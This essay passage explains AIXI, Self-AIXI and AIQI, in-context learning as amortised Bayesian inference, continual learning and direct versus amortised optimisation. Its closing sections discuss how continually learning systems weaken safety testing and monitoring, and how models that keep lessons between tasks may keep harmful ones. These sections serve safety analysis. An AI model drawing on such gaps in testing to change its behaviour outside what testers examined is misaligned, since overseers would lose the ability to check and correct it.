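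Kim and Lee tested such an agent, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns and does no search. To choose a move in rock-paper-scissors, it computes 27 probabilities, one for each of nine possible returns for each of three moves, while their MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 200 futures of four steps. They ran both agents eight times on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, and compared reward with running time. AIQI-CTW had the advantage on all three.

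The comparison favours AIQI in some respects. MC-AIXI-CTW had 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors and 40 on the grid, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 and 500 to get nearly optimal play. It also ran for only 10,000 steps, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. Under its exploration schedule, AIQI-CTW needed about 46,000 steps to reduce its rate of random actions to the permanent 1%. The experiment supports the claim that predicting returns takes little computation per decision, which matters most when experience is plentiful and computing time is limited.

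### Where the three agents still differ

| Agent | What it learns | What it computes before acting | What it is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | How plausible each environment is | The best action at every point in its tree of futures | Bayes-optimal from the first step, but its shortfall in the true environment may never disappear |
| Self-AIXI | The same, and how plausible each policy is as a description of itself | The average future after each action, then one maximum | Matches AIXI in the limit under a condition that can fail; with permanent random exploration, its shortfall ends up below ε |
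| AIQI | Which returns follow which actions | The average predicted return for each action, then one maximum | Shortfall ends up at or below ε, in the true environment and under the mixture |

An agent can act almost as well as AIXI would from the same position, whether it relies mostly on planning or mostly on learning. The choice between the two is partly a choice of when to do the computation. AIXI works out how it would respond to each possible discovery every time it acts, Self-AIXI remembers how it has responded before, and AIQI remembers only the rewards that followed its actions.

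The theorems about the limit don't cover a new agent with only two mornings left. AIXI goes to the bridge on the first morning, even though it has never made a choice before. Self-AIXI goes only if its self-model happens to predict that it will react sensibly to what it finds. AIQI has no returns to learn from yet, so its choice depends on its prior over predictors and on chance.

Permanent random exploration also carries a risk that doesn't fall over time. If one of three available actions is fatal and the agent acts at random one step in a hundred, it has about a 3.5% chance of surviving a thousand steps, even if it knows which action is fatal. AIXI would avoid that action for as long as it believed it to be fatal.

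## Trained networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

Self-AIXI and AIQI plan less than AIXI does, but they still apply Bayes' rule as they learn. A neural network trained to predict sequences from many different sources can replace this explicit updating. Its predictions for a new source can come very close to those of an exact Bayesian predictor, without any further change to its weights. The training method is called memory-based meta-learning, and the resulting adaptation is called in-context learning because the network adapts to data in its input, or context.

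### Training on many coins

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A training program repeats three steps:

1. It picks a coin at random.
2. It flips the coin many times and records the sequence.
3. It trains the network to predict each flip from the ones before it.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives this recipe for any class of tasks. The training data contain only the flips, not which coin produced them, so the network needs some form of memory. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, carries a summary from one flip to the next. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw on every earlier flip in its context.

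The usual measure of error is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the outcome. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two.

Out of 1,000 training sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first kind of coin and 100 from the second. The next flip is also heads in 320 + 20 = 340 of those 500, or 68%. After a single head, predicting 0.68 therefore gives the lowest average loss, about 0.90 bits. Predicting 0.8, as though the coin were certainly of the first kind, would give an average loss of 0.96 bits.

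Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the coin is of the first kind with probability 0.8, so the next flip is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The calculations agree because removing the sequences that start with tails leaves the two kinds of coin in their posterior proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". After two heads, 340 sequences are left, and 260 of them (about 76%) continue with a third head.

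### Why the best predictor is a Bayesian mixture

The argument works for any collection of tasks. If P(θ) is the probability that training picks task θ, the probability of a whole sequence x is

P(x) = Σ P(θ) · P(x | θ)

with the sum over all tasks. A network that gives sequences the probabilities π(x) has an average loss of

−Σ P(x) · log π(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ π)

H(P) is the entropy of the training sequences, which no choice of network weights can change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only if π and P agree. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces P. P is a mixture of the same form as AIXI's ξ, in which each task's prior weight is its frequency in training. Like ξ, the network predicts the next symbol by averaging the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. These probabilities change with every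 flip, but the network's weights stay fixed, so the network, like AIXI, is a fixed function of its history.

If the factory made coins of every bias equally often, the best prediction of the probability that the next flip is heads would be (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, that is 8/12. The network would need to store only the number of heads and the number of flips. It would keep these counts in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input, and the rule for using them would be in its weights.

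Researchers call this amortised inference, because training does a great deal of computation once and each later update takes a single run of the network. This isn't worthwhile for coins, since the exact formula fits on one line. It is more useful where the posterior has no simple formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained Transformers to produce full posteriors for several families of statistical model. On both real and synthetic data, the results often came close to those of slow sampling methods that statisticians treat as the gold standard.

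The derivation assumes that some setting of the weights can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Even then, the mixture contains only the hypotheses that training put there. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads, a perfect predictor trained on the two-coin factory would never learn the pattern. After every odd-numbered flip, it would give another head a probability of 0.68, even after a million flips, because neither hypothesis allows for alternation.

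### How close real networks come

Researchers have compared trained networks with exact predictors on problems where the exact answer can be computed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews several of these comparisons, most by its own authors. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues found that LSTMs trained to predict coin flips matched the exact predictor on new coins, and that the networks' internal states corresponded to the predictor's counts of heads and tails. They also trained networks to choose among slot machines whose odds were unknown, with similar success.

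In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested LSTMs and Transformers on predicting flips of a coin whose bias switches at unannounced moments. An exact predictor has to weigh every point where a switch might have happened. The networks' total loss over 256 flips was within about a hundredth of a nat of the exact predictor's (a nat is about 1.4 bits), and their predictions reset quickly after a switch. Networks trained on one pattern of switching also did worse on another pattern, much as the exact predictor for the first pattern did. This is good evidence that the networks had acquired a particular prior, because a general rule of favouring recent flips might also have predicted well but wouldn't have reproduced the exact predictor's weaknesses.

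In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues extended this work to sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The exact predictor for these sources is context tree weighting, the algorithm MC-AIXI-CTW uses to model its environment. Large networks matched its total loss and made nearly the same predictions even on individual sequences, although no one had programmed trees or counters into them.

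For ordinary text, nobody knows the true posterior, so this kind of check isn't possible. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that a language model could imitate Bayesian predictions through rules of thumb or memorised templates, and that we can't distinguish this from actual Bayesian inference by testing on natural language. The paper instead tests networks on tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise.

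### Training data from random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks to predict the output of programs rather than coins. They generated the programs at random and ran them on a universal Turing machine. If each bit of a program is set by a fair coin flip, the training sequences follow Solomonoff's prior, and the best possible network for such data would be Solomonoff's predictor.

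Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the programs' length and running time. They proved that the distribution of sequences approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise. Most random programs print something very simple, which a network learns little from, but the researchers showed that the programs don't have to be uniformly random. Under mild conditions, any computable distribution that gives every finite program a positive probability also leads to a universal prior, namely the ordinary prior for some other universal machine. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to choose the machine when they constructed a dogmatic prior. Generating programs with a simple statistical model increased the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Networks trained on the output had an advantage on tasks such as modular arithmetic and reversing a string.

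*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* extends the argument to language models, treating a vast and varied collection of text and code as a biased but roughly universal set of training tasks. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because human writing doesn't include the output of every program and a Transformer's context is finite. However, there is some indirect evidence from compression. A good predictor can compress data well by giving likely symbols short codes, and in 2024 Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, in this way. With its weights fixed, it compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and audio to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, which are formats designed for images and audio respectively.

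This doesn't save storage space, because whoever unpacks the files also needs the model, which is much larger than the gigabyte of data it compressed. The result is more useful as evidence about learning, since the model was never trained on images or sound. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that networks with up to 20 million parameters could beat standard compressors even when the network's size was counted, but only on kinds of data included in their training. Nobody has yet worked out at what size, between 20 million and several billion parameters, networks start to handle unfamiliar kinds of data, or how much of that ability comes from scale and how much from the training mix.

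### Chess without a search

Training can also take the place of planning. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate about 530 million positions from 10 million games. They then trained Transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The resulting program plays the move with the best predicted evaluation. It contains no search procedure, yet plays strong chess and solves difficult puzzles. The puzzles and nearly all the test positions were absent from the training data, so memorisation can't explain this performance.

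The networks never fully matched Stockfish, and it is unclear whether they do something like a search internally. Jenner and colleagues found that intermediate layers of a different chess network, Leela Chess Zero, represented future positions, so a single run of a network can include some looking ahead.

The chess result concerns a different ability from the coin experiments, though they are sometimes grouped together. A chess position contains everything relevant to choosing a move, so the network has nothing to learn as it plays. It gives the same position the same value after a hundred lost games as after none. Training built Stockfish's planning into the chess network, whereas it built belief updating into the coin networks.

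The Adaptive Agent combines the two. Its developers trained a large Transformer on a huge range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. On a new task, with only the reward to indicate the goal, it improves within a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people do, while conventional reinforcement learning would need millions of steps.

### Where the match breaks down

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 256 steps and also tested them on sequences of 1,024. Context tree weighting works at any length. On the longer sequences, the LSTMs became gradually worse, while the Transformers failed completely, probably because they label each input with its position and were never trained on labels above 256. A network can therefore match an exact algorithm almost perfectly at the lengths it was trained on without having learned the algorithm.

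Longer inputs don't always lead to collapse. *Universal priors* (2026) tested Transformers on a different statistical problem and found that they departed from Bayes' rule in an orderly way. A network trained on n observations and tested on a larger number, m, behaved like a Bayesian predictor that counts each observation as n/m of an observation. A coin predictor that worked this way and was trained on 256 flips would respond to 700 heads in 1,024 flips as if it had seen 175 heads in 256. Its best estimate of the bias would still be right, but its uncertainty would be about twice as large as it should be. More flips would keep refining the estimate, but the predictor would never become more confident than 256 flips allow.

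Language models depart from Bayesian prediction in another way. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that lead to them. For example, a predictor that starts by treating all coin biases as equally likely gives heads a probability of 2/3 after seven heads in ten flips. Another head would raise this to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13, and the average, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, is again 2/3. A predictor that moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.6 after a tail would average 0.8. It would therefore give the twelfth flip a higher chance of heads than the eleventh, with no evidence to distinguish them.

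Mathematicians call this absence of drift the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should, and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so the violations measure how far real models are from that ideal.

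The reply preserves the theorem but makes it less informative about actual language models. A model trained on web text also has good reason to give some weight to sources in which order matters, and an exact Bayesian with that prior could fail the test too. The violations therefore rule out the convenient Bayesian account, in which a language model given a list of coin flips assumes that their order doesn't matter, but they don't rule out every Bayesian account.

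A long context can also contain several tasks, which can interfere with each other. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified form of attention, the operation a Transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Because the same attention pools evidence from all the tasks, the predictions depend on their order, and later tasks can degrade performance on earlier ones, a form of forgetting that involves no change to the weights.

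### Knowing how to play and playing well

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. In the LMAct benchmark, Ruoss and colleagues gave language models up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) of expert play in six tasks, including noughts and crosses, chess and crosswords. The models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they played badly. More demonstrations often made no difference, and sometimes made the models play worse.

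An earlier system, DeepMind's Gato, learned more than 600 tasks by imitation but could not surpass the experts it imitated. On BALROG, a set of six game environments, the best models made only modest progress. A model that learns by imitation can also err by treating its own actions as evidence, though LMAct does not attribute its results to this error.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* called performance on interactive tasks brittle as of early 2026, but that judgement dated quickly. By late 2026, language models working as agents were regularly completing programming jobs that take a professional a full day. The benchmark results still show that a model's stated knowledge is a poor guide to how well it will act, but they describe particular models and don't set a limit for later ones. Developers also now use reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the model's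 own actions have consequences during training.

### Can a frozen network keep learning?

A network that infers a coin's bias is choosing among possibilities covered in its training. People also learn things that nobody had thought of when they were born, and build on them for decades. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that a network trained by imitation can't learn this way with its weights fixed.

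Byrnes's main example is a Transformer trained on records of another program learning an Atari game from scratch. That program learns by changing its own weights over a million or more steps. After training, engineers freeze the Transformer's weights and let it continue the pattern. Byrnes expects it to play as well as the program did in the records, but not to keep improving as the program would, because it would have to reproduce in its activations what millions of weight changes do in the program. He accepts that Solomonoff's predictor could keep improving, since its mixture of programs includes the learning program itself, but a real Transformer's hypotheses are limited to what a run of the network can compute.

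According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, some prompt will concentrate the posterior on a task if and only if the task has positive weight in the training mixture. Prompting also cannot produce some combinations of familiar tasks. For instance, no sequence of flips would lead the predictor trained on coins of every bias to expect a coin whose bias can only be 0.2 or 0.8. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody knows which tasks have positive weight in a language model trained on much of the internet.

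Critics of Byrnes's argument point out that a language model can spread its learning over many runs, because the text it writes becomes part of its input. It could work out a new concept, write down a good explanation, and build on it later. It also keeps internal representations of earlier tokens, and changing those can affect the next token in much the same way as changing the weights. Byrnes answers that notes are only more context. A person who has never studied linear algebra can't use a page about eigenvectors, however well written, without first spending weeks on matrices, which changes the brain. A model with fixed weights would have to make sense of the page from scratch for every token it produced. He predicts that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed would fail at the subject even with the textbooks in its context.

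Nobody has run that experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came close. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. When they gave it a few Python programs as examples, it could solve some programming problems. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct solutions were single-line programs or small edits to an example. This is far below what a model trained on the modern web can do, although the success rate rose slowly with model size.

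Both sides can cite this result as support. The models did use something absent from their training, but only in a very shallow way. They were also small by current standards, much of their training text contained scanning errors, and they were given a handful of examples instead of a textbook. Some later text had also got into the training data, since the model had information about Roosevelt's presidency. A fairer test would use a larger model that could write long notes to itself.

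The evidence from reinforcement learning is disputed too. In a method called Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues trained a Transformer on records of other agents learning, and it then improved at new tasks with its weights fixed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites this as a demonstration that a network can absorb a learning algorithm. Byrnes is unconvinced, because the Transformer could be reproducing what the other agents worked out without having learned how to work such things out itself. To settle the question, one could end the records before the agents reach their best performance and see whether the Transformer surpasses the performance recorded. Byrnes has not found a study that convincingly shows a network doing this.

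Byrnes also noted that mathematicians hadn't seen language models produce useful new concepts. Within months, models were producing new mathematics so quickly that such claims had become risky to make. Willison (2026) described how OpenAI had used an unreleased model to make progress on ten problems whose main results hadn't improved in at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. These advances don't refute Byrnes's main claim, which is about learning that accumulates over years, because each problem was a separate task in an existing field. They do show how much a model can discover without the ability he describes. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes learning that builds on itself as the weakest point of current language models, but questions whether any particular achievement requires it.

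Two forum posts from 2026 disagree on whether this kind of learning can replace weight updates. *When Memories Get Good* argues that a long context and good notes can do so for most purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that in-context learning probably only recombines representations the model already has, and that new abstractions may require new weights. It adds that no frontier model yet learns new abstractions by changing its weights while in use.

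### Writing the context into the weights

Updating a model's weights one lesson at a time causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites the old. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured this by teaching a language model six sets of facts in turn. After the five later sets, the model retained 19.3% of its initial recall of the first. When half of the training material for each later set came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%.

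Rehearsal helped the model remember old facts, but it didn't stop the model from getting worse at learning new ones. The model learned 54.8% of the first set of facts but only 18.5% of the sixth, almost the same as without rehearsal. At the end it could recall 31.0% of all the facts, up from 12.6% without rehearsal but only about half of what it could have learned by studying everything at once.

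Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models that had stopped giving a correct answer sometimes still showed traces of it in the probabilities they assigned. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, larger models forget less, especially after extensive pretraining. Otherwise, language models could hardly retain what they learn through their usual series of training stages.

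Several methods use in-context learning to decide what the weights should store. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an article and a worked answer in its context, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions without them. The student reached 89% accuracy by a strict measure, but did worse when the teacher's context contained only the article or only the answer. This approach is attractive because language models often generalise more broadly from what is in their context than from ordinary training on the same material. However, it isn't possible to distil every conversation a model has, so the system still needs a way to select what is worth keeping.

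*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that adjusts some of its weights as it reads, using its context as training data so that it predicts the context better. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to work well without further changes, so the method adds an outer round of training that optimizes them to work well after the adjustment. This is the coin factory's procedure, except that the network adapts to each new source by changing its weights as well as its activations.

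This bears on one of the replies to Byrnes, that imitation could train a system whose own learning includes weight updates. He would accept such a system as a genuine continual learner, but would attribute its learning to the update rule its programmers wrote, not to the imitation. How much such a system could learn is an empirical question, and computation is one of the obstacles. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that calculating full updates through every adapted layer for each stretch of text would take a lot of computation, and uses a substitute that needs less.

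In-context learning may also help protect what the weights already hold. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model that infers its current task more accurately can confine its updates to the weights that matter for that task. For example, a model trained on both kinds of coin could revise what it has stored about the first kind without disturbing what it has stored about the second. Chan also warned that widespread continual learning would undermine many methods of evaluating and aligning AI systems, because these methods depend on the model staying the same after testing.

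## The case against a clean split between learning and inference

Engineers freeze a model's weights for practical reasons, and most attempts to let models keep learning after release have practical motives too. AIXI suggests a reason of principle for thinking that the freeze was never necessary. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. AIXI is a coherent standard for ideal agency.
2. AIXI has no separate learning phase, since one equation governs every action from the first to the last.
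3. AIXI's choices depend on what it expects to learn from them.
4. If an ideal agent lacks some feature, that feature isn't essential to intelligence.
5. Therefore a split between learning and inference isn't essential to intelligence.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but its parts have supporters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* supports the first premise by calling AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single agents, and the London non-profit AIXI Labs presents AIXI as the theoretical limit of what AI could do. The second and third premises follow from Hutter's equation. The fourth usually goes unstated. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) conclude in *Position* that many deployed agents ought to keep learning, which is a stronger claim than step 5, but they argue from the conditions real systems face rather than from AIXI.

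### How good the ideal has to be

Criticism of AIXI has weakened the claim that it is optimal, but not the claim that it has no separate training phase. A bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting well, and Leike and Hutter wrote that their theorem on Pareto optimality undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI. But even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI has no training phase, because changing the universal machine that defines the prior changes what the agent believes and does, not the form of its equation.

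In one game, a robot gets a reward only if it rewrites its own program so that another player can check that it will keep its side of a bargain. AIXI can't win this game, because its actions can't change its own program. The robot wins by making sure that it won't respond to later temptations. An ideal agent that lived inside the physical world might therefore sometimes choose to freeze part of its behaviour in advance.

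Step 5 doesn't require AIXI to be an ideal, though, because one highly intelligent agent without separate learning and inference phases would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't require them. Cole Wyeth, who founded AIXI Labs, provisionally makes a similarly limited claim, which the organisation calls the "modest stance", that AIXI is only the smallest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Aram Ebtekar is investigating the more ambitious idea that Solomonoff induction is an ideal.

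The weaker version of the argument has to count AIXI as a possible agent, though no physical machine could run it. People are an obvious alternative example, since they learn and act throughout their lives. The question of whether people really lack a training phase came up in an online discussion of AIXI's faults.

### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, saw AIXI's lack of a separate training phase as a defect. He suspected that AIXI is misleading to think about, largely because it has no reusable parameters and just memorises every input. As a result, it has no episodes (separate attempts at a task, with a reset in between), no distinction between training and deployment, and no behaviour that reward reinforces.

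The point about memorising is only half right. AIXI does store its whole history, but its predictions generalise because short programs that fit the past also predict the future. A table of those programs' posterior weights would serve equally well as a reusable summary. Ngo is right about reinforcement. Suppose the newcomer crosses the bridge on a holiday, gets a reward of 1, and sees a sign reading "open today only". AIXI treats both the reward and the sign as evidence about the bridge, and goes back to the main road. A standard policy-gradient method would make another crossing more likely after the same reward, and would need further failures to undo the change.

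One participant replied that the lack of episodes makes AIXI more realistic for many problems, though not for simulated games. They also suggested that many of the programs in AIXI's mixture might have reusable parameters and reinforce behaviour internally, but later withdrew the idea. Those programs only predict the environment, and the expectimax search chooses the actions. AIXI would discard any program that steered the agent by predicting rewards that didn't arrive. Ngo agreed that the suggestion had been a mistake.

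Another participant said that people have no split between training and deployment either. Ngo disagreed, arguing that evolution is the training, a lifetime is the deployment, and the genome holds the reusable parameters.

Ngo's analogy fits the networks that learn from their context, because their training also produces a learner rather than a finished set of answers. But in the analogy, deployment corresponds to the period in which a person learns to talk, read and do a job, so learning happens on both sides of the boundary between training and deployment. AIXI's counterpart to the genome is its prior, which no data shaped. AIXI therefore leaves out the process that produces a learner and everything that can go wrong in it. That omission is serious for someone who worries about how training shapes a system's goals, but it doesn't count against step 5.

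### Parts, phases and the meanings of "inference"

An agent that doesn't learn and plan in separate phases can still have separate parts for learning and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes AIXI's learning as a steady narrowing of the possible environments, without mentioning choices. Because the update doesn't depend on the plan, one could use the learning half on its own as a forecaster. The second premise is only that both halves keep running throughout the agent's life.

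The third premise is true of AIXI, but it is independent of the second. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers as they type, keeps learning without taking any account of what it will learn. According to Behdin and colleagues, it handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers use programmers' reactions to train a new version every one and a half to two hours. They train it to maximise the expected reward of a single suggestion:

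J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the suggestion and θ stands for the parameters. The formula contains no later rewards, so a suggestion gets no credit for information that would improve later suggestions. The newcomer on their last morning likewise gives no weight to information that would only help later. Networks trained to choose among slot machines with unknown odds have the opposite combination, since they can explore to learn while their weights stay fixed.

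Step 5 is also ambiguous, because "inference" has two senses. In the statistical sense, the step is true of every Bayesian learner, so the example of AIXI adds nothing. In the run-time sense, AIXI could even support the opposite conclusion. It computes one fixed function of its history, so an engineer could describe it as a frozen network with an unlimited context that only does run-time inference.

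The same ambiguity affects the formal definition of continual learning that Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Behdin and colleagues adopt. An agent has a set of policies and a learning rule that chooses among them as data arrive. It stops learning when it settles on one policy for good, and a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never settle. If a policy chooses today's route from today's weather, a newcomer who thinks like AIXI may keep changing policies for life. If a policy takes the entire diary as input, the same newcomer settled on one before the first morning. Behdin and colleagues accept that changing the policy set can turn a continual learner into a non-continual one. Whether AIXI ever starts or stops learning therefore depends on how one divides its single function into a policy and a rule for changing it.

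### From an unlimited agent to limited ones

Existing systems may have a split between learning and inference even if an agent could do without one. Similarly, a real chess program may benefit from a book of openings, even though a player with unlimited computing power would have no use for it.

AIXI also gives little guidance on whether engineers should remove the split. It is by definition a perfect Bayesian learner, so it doesn't overwrite what it learned earlier or gradually lose its ability to learn, as networks can. Its old data also remains usable, and an observation from twenty years ago still counts in full. By contrast, Cursor's developers use a training method whose formula holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update they can't use earlier user reactions to calculate the next one.

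The best case against freezing real systems starts from limits that AIXI doesn't have. Lewandowski and colleagues contrast AIXI, which is unconstrained but incomputable, with agents smaller than their worlds. Behdin and colleagues apply this idea to deployment. If an agent can reach an optimal policy with the resources it has, it should find that policy and stop learning. Schaeffer and colleagues' checkers program did this in 2007 by provably solving the game. If an agent can't reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward it can trust, stopping gives up improvements that the reward could have guided.

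A policy that was good at release may not stay good, for four reasons. An agent's own actions change its situation, as when the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger and so moves the driver across town. The world changes for other reasons, such as seasons and wear. People change their minds about what they want from the system. And some situations never came up in training. Sutton and colleagues also found in 2007 that an agent that keeps adjusting can beat one that settles on a fixed policy even if the world never changes, provided that the agent sees only part of it.

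Lyft's matching system, introduced in 2021, was the first documented one of its kind to keep updating its policy from live results. It brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures show that learning from live feedback can improve results, but neither compares continual learning with frequent, well-timed retraining. The two are hard to tell apart in Cursor's case because each version keeps its weights until the next release. Cursor still alternates between training and use, but the cycle takes about two hours instead of months. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule. They object mainly to people outside the agent deciding when and how it happens.

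Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to systems with a reliable reward signal. Engineers could monitor a robot vacuum cleaner closely in a factory, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback, and a continual learner with a worn sensor can learn the wrong lessons.

Some researchers keep the division but base it on speed. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats a language model's parameters as slow weights, which preserve its general abilities, and its context as fast weights, which the system revises in response to written feedback. On reasoning tasks, training both together was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the parameters alone. It also changed the original model less, which left it better able to learn the next task. AIXI does not need this division because a single set of posterior weights handles both fast and slow changes. For a network, the experiment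 suggests that a good division between fast and slow learning may work better than no division.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Agents also differ in when they do their computing. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge calls a system a direct optimiser if it works out the best response to each new situation on the spot. For a situation x, it searches for the answer y with the lowest loss:

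y\*(x) = arg min_y L(x, y)

An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of solved cases (xᵢ, yᵢ). It looks for parameters φ that bring the outputs of a function f close to the known solutions, with D measuring the distance between them:

φ\* = arg min_φ Σᵢ D(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

From then on, it answers each new case by evaluating the function, which is usually much cheaper than a search.

Suppose the newcomer needs ten minutes with a map to find the best route to an address. If they spend fifty hours learning the streets, they need only one minute. That saves nine minutes a trip, so after 334 trips they have saved more time than they spent learning. If the council then introduces a new one-way system, a newcomer with an up-to-date map can plan around it at once, while one who relies on memory has to relearn many routes.

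Millidge classes AIXI and tree search as direct optimisation, and model-free reinforcement learning and most neural networks as amortised optimisation. A 2023 summary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two categories as ends of a spectrum, with AIXI at the direct end. Programs like AlphaGo fall in between because a learned function guides their search. People also fall in between, since they rely on habit for familiar tasks and plan for difficult new ones.

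Millidge's essay uses "inference" both for computing a posterior and for running a network. In an amortised system the two can coincide, because a single run of the network outputs an approximate posterior. That may be one reason people switch between the two meanings without noticing.

A system's place on this spectrum doesn't determine whether it goes on learning from new data:

| | Stops updating after release | Keeps updating |
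|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct | A chess program that searches with a fixed evaluation function | AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW |
| Mostly amortised | A language model with frozen weights that answers immediately | Cursor Tab, AIQI |

AIXI differs from a frozen language model in both search and updating, so someone comparing the two can easily attribute the effects of one difference to the other. AIXI can respond well to a situation unlike any it has met because it searches, and it will later know more about that situation because it updates.

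Millidge expects the two kinds of optimiser to raise different safety problems. Given more computing time, a direct optimiser can do things unlike anything it has done before, so its designers must rely almost entirely on getting the reward function right. An amortised system generalises from its training data, so its designers can also shape that data, and its behaviour is more likely to stay close to what they have already seen. For example, if asked for a textbook from the year 2100, a perfect model of today's internet would produce what people today would write under that title, not a real textbook from 2100.

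This contrast has become less sharp. As a commenter on the summary pointed out, MuZero is a direct optimiser built from learned functions. A learned function might also carry out a search itself. Millidge thought that a single run of a network left little room for search, but that a model could spread one over many runs by passing text from each run to the next. Models now routinely write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the same frozen network can answer an easy question almost immediately and search at length on a hard one. Developers also train models on solutions found by such searches. The textbook example therefore applies much less to a system that learns from answers it has worked out and checked than to one that imitates human writing.

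### Testing a system that keeps learning

Many safety tests assume that the system people use is the one the testers examined. Suppose a bus company tests an automatic dispatcher on 3,000 randomly chosen mornings and finds no serious error. If the dispatcher and the mix of mornings stay the same, the company can be 95% confident that serious errors occur on fewer than one morning in a thousand. A dispatcher with that error rate would get through 3,000 mornings without a serious error only about 5% of the time. The calculation no longer applies once the dispatcher is updated. If it updates every two hours, it has twelve versions a day, and each would need its own 3,000-morning test to support the same claim.

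Behdin and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes. They recommend testing a system for as long as it learns, and say its operators should monitor its performance, watch for drift, check that it stays within safety limits, and keep an older policy ready to take over. Lyft's engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing their system everywhere, they alternated in live operation between policies for matching riders with drivers and compared the results.

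This kind of monitoring works well for mistakes that are frequent, visible and minor, such as sending the wrong driver. It protects much less against a rare mistake that does lasting damage, because the damage may be the first sign of trouble. Behdin and colleagues count the need for human intervention as a drawback of the usual cycle, but it can help a safety tester, who can refuse each time someone proposes to retrain and release the system.

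Frozen weights give only limited assurance about how a system will behave. If a dispatcher considers only whether it is raining and whether the last bus was late, it can face four situations, and testers can try them all. If it considers whether the bus was on time or late on each of the last thirty mornings, it can face more than a billion. AIXI is the extreme case, a fixed function that never receives the same input twice. A language model with a long context is closer to AIXI than to the simple dispatcher, since it can learn from what it reads. Tests cover less when later data can greatly change what the system does, which can happen even if the weights stay the same.

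Many present systems forget whatever they picked up in one conversation when the next begins. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia and warns of serious consequences for alignment research that assumes frozen weights if models stop forgetting. Forgetting is inconvenient for users, but it helps testers because it returns the model to the state they examined. A model that retains lessons between tasks, in its weights or in notes, can also retain harmful ones.

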